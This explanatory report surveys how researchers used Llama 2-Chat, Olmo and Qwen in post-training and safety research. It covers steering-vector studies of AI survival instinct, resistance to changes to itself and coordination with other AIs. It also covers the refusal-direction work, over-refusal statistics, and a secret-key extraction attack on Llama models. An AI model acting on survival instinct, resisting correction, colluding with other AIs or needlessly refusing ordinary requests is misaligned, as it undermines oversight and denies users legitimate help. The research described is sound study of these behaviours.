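Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3 Think 32B at $2.75 million, for 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors at $2 an hour each. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about nine, much of it spent trying several learning rates and evaluating the results. A further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the same price. Tülu 3 70B's final RLVR run took one thirty-ninth as many GPU-hours. The main reason for the difference is the length of Olmo's reasoning. Its answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about five times as much computing as learning from them.

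The first full RLVR run for the 7B Think model took about 15 days, and improved software achieved similar results in six. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* also reported Ai2's statement that pretraining the 7B model was 2.5 times as efficient as pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, in GPU-hours per token. That figure measures how fast the hardware processed text, not how much the model learned from it.

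The $2.75 million covers a recipe that Ai2 had already worked out on smaller models, so it leaves out most of the research cost. The institute's funding gives a better idea of the scale of the work. Ai2 received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open models and the computing infrastructure for them.

Repeating the published stages is much easier. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, reran Olmo 3's SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the released data, using only eight processors for DPO. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the SFT and DPO stages and left RLVR for later work. Nobody outside Meta can repeat Llama 3's stages in this way without its data.

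Open developers have not settled on one recipe. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5, a fully open Swiss model released in 2026, puts reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with a separate alignment stage. Meta used a similar order for Llama 4. Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models must compete on performance, not just replicate models that are six to twelve months old. By that standard, an exact copy of the Llama 3 recipe would have been of limited use by the time anyone managed to make one.

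## Why did so many safety experiments use Llama 2-Chat?

Outsiders could study Llama 2-Chat even though they could not repeat Meta's post-training without its data. Anyone who downloads the model can read the numbers inside the network while it answers, change them and see the effect. Companies that keep their weights private usually let outsiders see only the text their models produce.

Touvron and colleagues had complained that the cost and secrecy of post-training were limiting alignment research, and Meta released the weights for research as well as commercial use. The smallest version could also fit on one ordinary graphics card, since its 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, while the 70B version needs 140 gigabytes. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) required open models to fit within standard graphics memory, and Llama 2 was one of the five it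 picked. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models and found a growing gap between the sizes of the models researchers studied and those developers released.

Llama 2-Chat had been through a large company's full safety training, and Meta had published an account of it. Vicuna and Alpaca were just as small, but their developers had done little safety training. Meta also released the Llama 2 base model, so researchers could compare the network before and after post-training. They could not tell which stage of post-training had caused a difference, because Meta did not release the versions in between.

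### How often did researchers use it?

No one seems to have published a count of the safety papers that used Llama 2-Chat. The nearest figure covers all of science and every Llama model. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found that, among 2024 papers using several families of language model, 58.7% included Llama.

Safety benchmarks from the period commonly included Llama 2-Chat. Röttger and colleagues tested the 70B version, and OR-Bench tested all three sizes. *Safetywashing* (2024) also included all three among the 26 chat models it used to examine whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. These examples are too few to estimate what share of benchmarks included the model.

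Benchmarks that list the same model may also have tested it under different conditions. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) ran its models once without a system prompt and once with a safety prompt. On XSTest, the choice of system prompt had greatly affected how often Llama 2-Chat refused needlessly.

### Steering a model from the inside

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery (then at Anthropic), Gabrieli and four colleagues used Llama 2-Chat to test a way of changing a model's behaviour without further training. A language model processes text in layers, and between layers it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The researchers looked for a pattern in those numbers that corresponded to a behaviour such as flattery.

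They gave the model multiple-choice questions in pairs. Both copies of a question were identical except for the last letter, which chose the answer showing the behaviour in one copy and the opposite answer in the other. The steering vector for layer $L$ is the average difference between the two:

$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in D} \big[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $p$ is a question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the two answer letters, and $a_L$ is the list of activations at the answer letter. As the model generates text, the researchers add $\lambda v_L$ to the activations at every token after the prompt. A positive $\lambda$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

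The table shows the average probability that the 13B model gave to the answer matching each behaviour, over 50 new questions.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making up facts | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Preferring a small reward now | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
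| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Flattery | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the vector strengthened six of the seven behaviours, and subtracting it weakened all seven. Steering did little harm to general knowledge. On a standard test, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

The results varied more between behaviours when the 7B model wrote its own answers and GPT-4 scored them out of 10. The score for preferring a small reward went from 0.20 with the vector subtracted to 4.38 with it added, but the score for refusal only went from 4.60 to 4.62. Evidently, getting the model to choose the letter for a refusal doesn't mean it will refuse when writing its own answer. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticised the method for adding the same amount however strongly the model already shows the behaviour, which makes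 the outcome hard to predict.

Panickssery and colleagues also made vectors from the base model. These steered Llama 2-Chat too, and worked best between layers 10 and 15, roughly where the two models' vectors were unusually similar. This suggests that Meta's post-training left some of the network's existing representations of these behaviours in place. Researchers outside Meta could run this test only because they had the weights of both models.

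### How do chat models represent refusal?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to refusal, but across several model families. It covered 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters: three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, two of Llama 3, and eight models from the Qwen, Yi and Gemma families.

For each model, the researchers took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just before the model began to answer. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gave a vector $r$ for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of instructions. They then added this vector to the activations for 100 harmless requests, and the models went from typically answering such requests to typically refusing them. When asked for three physical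 benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that the information could be dangerous because yoga can strain the body.

Meta and Google had trained their models with preference data, while the Qwen and Yi models had only been fine-tuned. The effect appeared in all five families, so it was not specific to Meta's training method. This is the best example of a finding about Llama 2-Chat that also holds for other models.

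Later findings made the picture more complicated. *Minionese* reviews evidence that many directions can each control refusal, and that models represent "this is harmful" separately from "I should refuse". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on the model's lack of an ability. Each had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between proper and needless refusals. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) measured this effect on wording in Gemma 2 9B. Adding the direction for harmful requests raised safety-related words from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens when the model answered questions about itself.

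### Was Llama 2-Chat typical?

Llama 2-Chat was unusually cautious overall. *SAGE* (2025) found the Llama 2 family the safest of the models it tested and noted its high refusal rates. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gave models ordinary tasks to perform on harmful text. A higher score means the model complied more often.

| Model | Average risk score |
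|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.043 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.087 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.118 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.355 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.389 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.438 |

The most useful comparison is with Vicuna v1.5, because LMSYS built it on the same pretrained Llama 2 base model as Llama 2-Chat. The fivefold difference in their scores must therefore come from post-training.

Meta's safety training may explain why so many experiments used Llama 2-Chat. On prompts tagged as risky, PPO rewarded the model for safety alone. Context distillation also trained it to respond as if it had been given a safety instruction, so running it without a system prompt is not a neutral condition, as it would be for a model without such training.

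Such a cautious model can distort an experiment. Llama 2-Chat at least partly refused every unsafe prompt in XSTest, so even a good new method for preventing harmful answers would have shown no benefit on those prompts. A method for reducing needless refusals could have shown an unusually large improvement, but might achieve much less on a model that seldom refuses.

The choice of models can also change a study's general conclusion. Cui and colleagues had found that models that refused toxic prompts more often nearly always refused harmless ones more often too. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and harmful answers. One model, Airavata, needlessly refused 40.7% of the time and still gave harmful answers 11.7% of the time. The two studies also used different scoring, so the choice of models may explain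 only part of the difference in their results.

Not every Llama model is cautious. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests models acting as agents over several turns, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate of unsafe behaviour among 12 models, at over 70%.

### Which results carried over?

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) repeated Panickssery's method on 40 datasets with Llama 2-Chat 7B and a Qwen model twice its size. They measured how strongly each model preferred the answer showing the behaviour at seven steering strengths, then fitted a straight line to the results. A steep upward slope means steering works, and a downward slope means it pushes the model away from the behaviour.

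The researchers fitted a line for each question as well as for the average, and found that for several behaviours, steering backfired on almost half of the questions. The average can hide this, because if steering raises the preference by 3 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average still rises by 1. Some vectors also worked better when the desired answer was "A" or "Yes", even though the researchers had balanced the training examples.

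Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, so ease of steering depends more on the behaviour than on the model. The models differed more when the prompt changed. Vectors generally worked less well, and the loss was greater for Qwen.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods much more widely, on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's predictions at its last layer with those at an earlier one. Its developers had reported results only for the first LLaMA. On a test of truthfulness, DoLa raised that model's accuracy from 26% to 32%, but it made no difference to Meta's later Llama 2 7B (29%) and Llama 3 8B (32%), and it lowered Qwen 2 7B's accuracy from 39% to 37%.

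The other two methods try to capture a task, such as translating a word, in a vector that replaces the examples a user normally puts in the prompt. A vector was counted as successful if it reached 90% of the accuracy that five examples give. With default settings, one method succeeded in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Tuning the settings for each combination raised this to 52%. The second method succeeded in 35%.

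Many researchers nevertheless generalise without checking. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. It found that 34 of them extended claims from the tested models to others without enough evidence, and only five of those 34 discussed the problem. In the paper's own experiment, 1,000 attempts to make a model reveal a secret key succeeded 6% of the time with Llama 2 7B and 21% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. Compressing a model to fit on a smaller graphics card can also change the result. One 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B revealed the key 30% of the time, compared with 11% for the full-precision version from the same source.

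### When Qwen was the default

Training research offers a clearer example of a result specific to one model family. By 2025, outside experiments on RLVR usually started from Alibaba's Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the reward for correct answers with progressively worse rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

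| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. They nearly always failed on models outside the Qwen family. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained only from informative rewards, and by about 7 points at most. OLMo 2 7B improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Two recently published training methods also did well on Qwen models and often failed on others.

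Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as it reasoned, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with useless rewards. If each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, a rise to 90% would lift accuracy only from 49.4% to 57.6%. That is about 8 of the 21 points gained from random rewards, so something else must also have improved.

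In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues explained how random rewards could strengthen a habit. GRPO discards any update that would push a token's probability further beyond a set limit, often 20% above or below its old value. For a token with a probability of 90%, the limits are 72% and 108%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the upper limit never blocks an increase. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but once it falls below 72%, GRPO discards further decreases and still applies increases. On average, a likely token therefore becomes likelier. This helps if the model's common habits are good, as Qwen's were in mathematics.

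*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers another explanation, linking the gains to answers that Qwen had memorised. The original results give this some support. Random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, but useless rewards added at most 4.5 on the 2025 contest, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that gains like these should at least beat what a better prompt alone achieves. Their objection is serious because even an irrelevant prompt could sharply raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before any training.

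Whatever the causes, a team that had tested only Qwen could have credited its reward for an improvement that random rewards would also have produced. Llama provided a check on results from Qwen, the favourite model, but safety researchers who tested only Llama 2-Chat had no such check.

### What do safety researchers use in 2026?

Llama's share of model use in science generally has fallen. Dunivin found Llama in 41.3% of the papers from the first half of 2026 that used several model families, down from its 2024 peak, while Qwen appeared in 62.1% and Gemma in 14.6%. Among papers that used only one family, 22.0% used Qwen, 8.6% used Llama and 1.9% used Gemma.

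Gemma seems more prominent in work on model internals than those figures suggest. *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, needed 720 separately fine-tuned models and used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for all of them. It explains that experiments on this model run quickly and that researchers already have tools for it. One of these tools is GemmaScope, a public set of networks that break Gemma's activations into parts that people may be able to interpret. Gemma 2 therefore appeals to researchers partly because of the tools available for it, while Llama 2-Chat had appealed to them because of its safety training and Meta's account of that training.

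Some researchers now routinely test more than one model family. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) did its main experiments on Gemma 2 2B and repeated them on Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and two models with a different architecture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still used the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat by default, steering at layer 13 as Panickssery and colleagues had. Keeping the old model makes new results easy to compare with earlier ones, but leaves open whether the findings apply to current assistants.

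Gemma 2 may also turn out to be an awkward default. When Da Silva and colleagues investigated why their results were uneven, they found that the 9B version's early layers already put almost all the probability on one next token, while the other models' early layers still spread it across many. This may be because Google trained the 9B version to imitate a larger model's predictions.

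## Which outside research changed because of the reports?

Researchers can use a model without learning anything from the report published with it, so the many experiments on Llama 2-Chat are weak evidence that Meta's reports influenced anyone. Citation counts are not much better, because people who merely use Llama 2 cite the same report. A convincing case of influence would pass four tests:

1. The work came after the report.
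2. The researchers gave the report as a reason for doing it.
3. They copied a detail that the report was the first to disclose.
4. No other cause explains the work equally well.

Several other things also shaped outside research in this period. Meta released model weights along with its reports, and some research needed only the weights. For example, outsiders could have measured Llama 2-Chat's needless refusals even if Meta had never described its training. DPO, published two months before Llama 2, reduced the compute needed for preference training enough for small groups to do it. ChatGPT had already drawn researchers to RLHF, and both RAFT and RRHF appeared three months before Llama 2. Meta's licences also limited what people could do with its models' answers.

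*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* came out on 23 July 2024, after most of the best-known outside papers on iterative preference training, reward models and open preference data, so it could not have influenced them. Any influence the reports had on those papers would have to come from the Llama 2 report, published a year earlier.

### Iterative preference training

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) at Salesforce and the University of Illinois set out to give open developers a reproducible version of iterative RLHF. They wrote that Anthropic's 2022 project and Llama 2 had shown how much a model gains from repeated rounds of new comparisons, but that outsiders lacked full access to the data, models and training details. They also said that Llama 2 had motivated them to combine existing comparisons with new ones collected during training.

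Llama 2's annotators compared pairs of answers sampled at different temperatures, which made the two answers less alike. Dong and colleagues cited this practice and sampled half of their answers at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7.

Human annotators were too expensive for "RLHF Workflow", so it trained a reward model on public preference data to judge answers instead. In each of three rounds, the assistant wrote several answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and DPO trained the assistant on all the pairs collected so far.

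| 8B model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 10.2 | 7.69 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
| After ordinary DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 79.8 | 63.4 |
| After iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 8.16 | 79.6 | 61.6 |

Iterative training clearly raised conversation scores but made little difference to mathematics or coding. Part of the gain may reflect length, since the iteratively trained model gave much longer answers than the SFT model. The team could have raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.8, but versions that scored that high did much worse on academic tests.

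This is good evidence that the Llama 2 report influenced the project, though not that the project depended on the report. Dong and Xiong had led the work on RAFT, so they were interested in repeated training before Llama 2 came out. They used DPO because it was easier to tune and needed less compute than PPO. Both the assistant and the reward model started from Llama 3 weights.

The theory behind their method came from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which analysed training with existing comparisons, new ones or both. One result helps explain why a few large batches can be enough. With a suitable way of choosing varied answers, the number of rounds depends mainly on how complex the problem is. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many comparisons in each round, but hardly any more rounds.

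*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) drew less on Meta's work. It cited Llama 2 alongside earlier work as an example of the standard method, and as one of three sources showing that reward models predict human choices only about 70% of the time. Ye, Xiong and colleagues thought the usual reward model might partly explain this low accuracy, because it gives each answer a single score and so cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

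Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Scores that put A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so they predict 67% of choices correctly for the first two pairs but only 33% for the third, or 56% overall. A model that takes both answers as input and predicts the winner could reach 67% on every pair.

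Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Llama 3 8B. The one that compared answers directly scored 94.8% on reasoning, while the usual kind, which scores each answer separately, reached 87.8%. Their results in other categories were much closer. Circular preferences can't explain the gain in reasoning, because each pair had one correct answer and one wrong one. Comparing the answers directly may make the mistake easier to detect. Annotators' disagreements could also explain the 70% figure.

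In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both assistant and judge. The team came from Meta and New York University, so this is only partly outside research. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored each one three times and averaged the scores. The researchers used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest.

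In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the SFT model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time. This win rate rose to 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two, compared with 13.9% for Llama 2-Chat 70B. The model's agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. However, its answers more than doubled in average length, and it improved less at mathematics, coding and reasoning than at other tasks.

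Yuan and colleagues credited iterative DPO to another 2023 paper. They cited the Llama 2 report for its base model, its large number of human annotations and its safety reward models. They also used Llama 2-Chat to generate their new prompts. The weights therefore mattered more to this work than Meta's account of its training.

Researchers have since tried to explain how a model can improve by judging itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model already gives it. If $\beta$ is 1 and the current model is the reference, the formula behind DPO squares the answers' probabilities each round and rescales them to add up to 1. Two answers that start at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31% after one round, and to 84% and 16% after two. The model becomes more certain without any outside information, which helps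 only if its most likely answers are also its best.

### Reward models

In *UltraFeedback* (2023), published three months after the Llama 2 report, Cui, Yuan and colleagues copied Meta's method for training reward models. They trained a reward model called UltraRM from Llama 2 13B and kept the loss and training settings "exactly the same" as Meta's. They compared UltraRM's accuracy with the accuracies in Meta's report.

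| Human preference data | UltraRM, 13B | Meta's helpfulness model, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| Stanford, Reddit answers | 73.7% | 80.0% |

This is the clearest example of copying from either report. Cui and colleagues started from the weights, but they could not have learned Meta's loss or training settings from them. The copying shows that the report influenced how they trained the model, but not that it influenced their decision to train one.

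There is less evidence that Meta influenced how researchers test reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RewardBench* that reward models had received little study despite their importance to RLHF. They also found existing tests unsatisfactory because disagreements among annotators limited accuracy to 60–70%, and several newer datasets had no test set. RewardBench instead pairs answers where one is better for a reason people can check, such as the same program with and without a bug.

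The team tested more than 80 models on 2,985 such pairs. The best scored 96.9% on ordinary conversation but 76.8% on harder examples, many of which paired a good answer with a well-written answer to a slightly different question. One widely used 7B reward model got only 45.8% of the harder examples right, worse than guessing. UltraRM correctly preferred a helpful answer for 95% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, but it preferred a refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests.

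Lambert and colleagues cited Llama 2 only in passing, as an example of a model trained with RLHF. Meta, like other companies, had contributed to the shortage of open reward models by keeping its own private. Lambert had also analysed the Llama 2 report in Interconnects, so it may have influenced him in ways that the paper's citations don't show, though this would be hard to prove.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when developers used them for RLHF. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues responded with *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder test of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased messages from real users.

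For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. If it has a 90% chance of ranking the correct answer above each wrong one, and its mistakes are independent, it succeeds 73% of the time. This may partly explain why leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original test.

The team then checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predicted how well reward models choose answers. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The average quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores.

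RewardBench 2 scores were much less useful for PPO. The team trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with 17 reward models. Those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, close to what DPO achieved on the same preference data. But some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they had started from a different post-trained model, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct. Malik and colleagues advised developers to copy the recipe for a good reward model and apply it to their own assistant, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

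The Llama 2 report had some influence here as a record of normal practice. Malik and colleagues cited it, along with the OpenAI and Anthropic papers from 2022 and later work, when discussing the custom of training reward models for a single pass over the data. They found that a second pass sometimes helped, and eight of their 18 best models were trained with one. Researchers still use both benchmarks. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used them to compare methods for judging answers.

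### Open instruction and preference data

UltraFeedback's main contribution was the preference dataset that Zephyr's developers later used for DPO. For each instruction, Cui and colleagues collected four answers from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored each answer on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness. Tülu 3's team later used the same four qualities.

UltraFeedback tested whether four separate scores were better than one overall score by training a version of UltraRM on each. The separate scores raised average accuracy on four human preference datasets from 69.9% to 71.0%. Most of the gain came from one dataset of answers to search questions, where accuracy rose from 62.0% to 65.2%. But GPT-4 also saw all four answers together when giving the separate scores, and only one at a time when giving the overall score, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

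The researchers cited Llama 2 as one of several examples of companies succeeding with human feedback that open developers could not afford to collect. But the central idea, replacing human judges with a model, came from earlier work such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The project owed more to GPT-4 access and the high price of human labels than to anything Meta disclosed.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) complained in *Magpie* that Meta had released Llama 3 Instruct's weights but kept its training data private, so they looked for a way to extract similar data from the model itself. A chat program normally puts one marker before the user's message and another after it, and the model then writes the reply. Magpie gives the model only the opening marker. Because the model continues whatever text it receives, it writes a plausible user message, which Magpie then gives back to it to answer.

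The team collected 4 million instructions and answers in this way. The two main datasets took 820 GPU-hours, or about $1,640 at $2 an hour. To test them, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on Magpie's data and on several public datasets. SFT on Magpie's data alone worked better in conversation than SFT on public data followed by DPO on UltraFeedback. The model trained on Magpie's data also beat Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, although Meta had used over 10 million examples and preference training.

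That result shows how much an outsider can learn from a model's weights, at least for this style of conversation, though it does not show that Magpie recovered Meta's data. Developers often exclude users' messages from the SFT loss, yet the method works on models trained that way. Xu and colleagues suggested that such models may implicitly memorise what instructions look like, but left this for future research.

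Magpie appeared a month before the Llama 3 report, so the report can't have prompted it. The method also required no knowledge of Meta's training beyond the chat format, which every user of the model needs. Magpie is better evidence that open weights matter, and perhaps that researchers wanted information that a more detailed account of the data might have given them.

### What the licence changed

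Much of this research involved training one model on another's answers, which Meta's early licences restricted. The Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 and models derived from it. Read literally, this covered even a small safety experiment that fine-tuned another company's model on Llama 2's answers. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Llama 3 had a similar restriction.

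Despite the restriction, Llama 2-Chat's answers ended up in other models' training data. The UltraFeedback dataset drew answers from a pool of 17 models, including all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, and Zephyr's developers used the dataset to train a model based on Mistral 7B.

Meta removed the restriction with Llama 3.1. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Meta's announcement in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that developers could now use Llama's outputs to improve other models "for the first time". However, the licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained on those outputs to start its name with "Llama". This applies even to a model trained from scratch, which contains none of Llama's parameters. Lambert thought Meta had changed its terms because Meta benefits when other open models improve.

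Meta released the new licence, the 405B weights and the Llama 3 report together in July 2024, so the timing of a later increase in synthetic data would not be enough to tell which of them caused it. The details of individual projects can help separate their effects. A team that trained a different model on the 405B model's answers would need the weights and the licence, but not necessarily the report. If a team instead used GPT-4o to write code and then copied Meta's cycle of tests and revisions, it would be following the report, and Llama's licence would be irrelevant.

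### What did not change

Few academic groups copied the most expensive part of Meta's method, collecting new human comparisons after each round of training. Lambert remarked in 2024 that the open community had largely not reproduced iterative RLHF, and this remained mostly true. He wrote in Interconnects that academics had turned to online DPO, which also uses new answers but puts much less emphasis on the data collected between rounds.

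Cost was an important reason for replacing human annotators with models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) presents self-rewarding methods as a way to avoid paying for new human preferences. *RLHF Workflow* had also replaced annotators with a reward model. Both approaches repeated training as Meta did, but left out the repeated human checks that could correct the judging model's mistakes.

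Sharing human data does not fully solve this problem, because comparisons of one model's answers may not help another model. Lambert recalled in Interconnects that his team at Hugging Face had tried and failed to transfer data this way, using a small paid contract.

There are partial exceptions. *Safe RLHF* (2023), from Peking University, used human judgements over three rounds. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) released human-annotated preferences for a variety of tasks and languages. This helps with the shortage of open human data, but releasing a dataset is different from repeatedly asking people to judge a model as it improves.

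The table summarises how strongly the evidence links each line of research to Meta's reports.

| Direction | Evidence of influence | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative and online preference training | Moderate. RLHF Workflow named Llama 2 as a motivation and adopted its use of varied temperatures. | DPO's low cost |
| Training reward models | Strong for technical details. UltraRM copied Meta's loss and settings. | The Llama 2 weights |
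| Testing reward models | Weak. RewardBench cited Llama 2 only in passing. | Wider interest in RLHF after ChatGPT |
| Open instruction and preference data | Weak. UltraFeedback took its main idea from elsewhere, and Magpie came before the Llama 3 report. | GPT-4's cheap labels for UltraFeedback, and open weights for Magpie |
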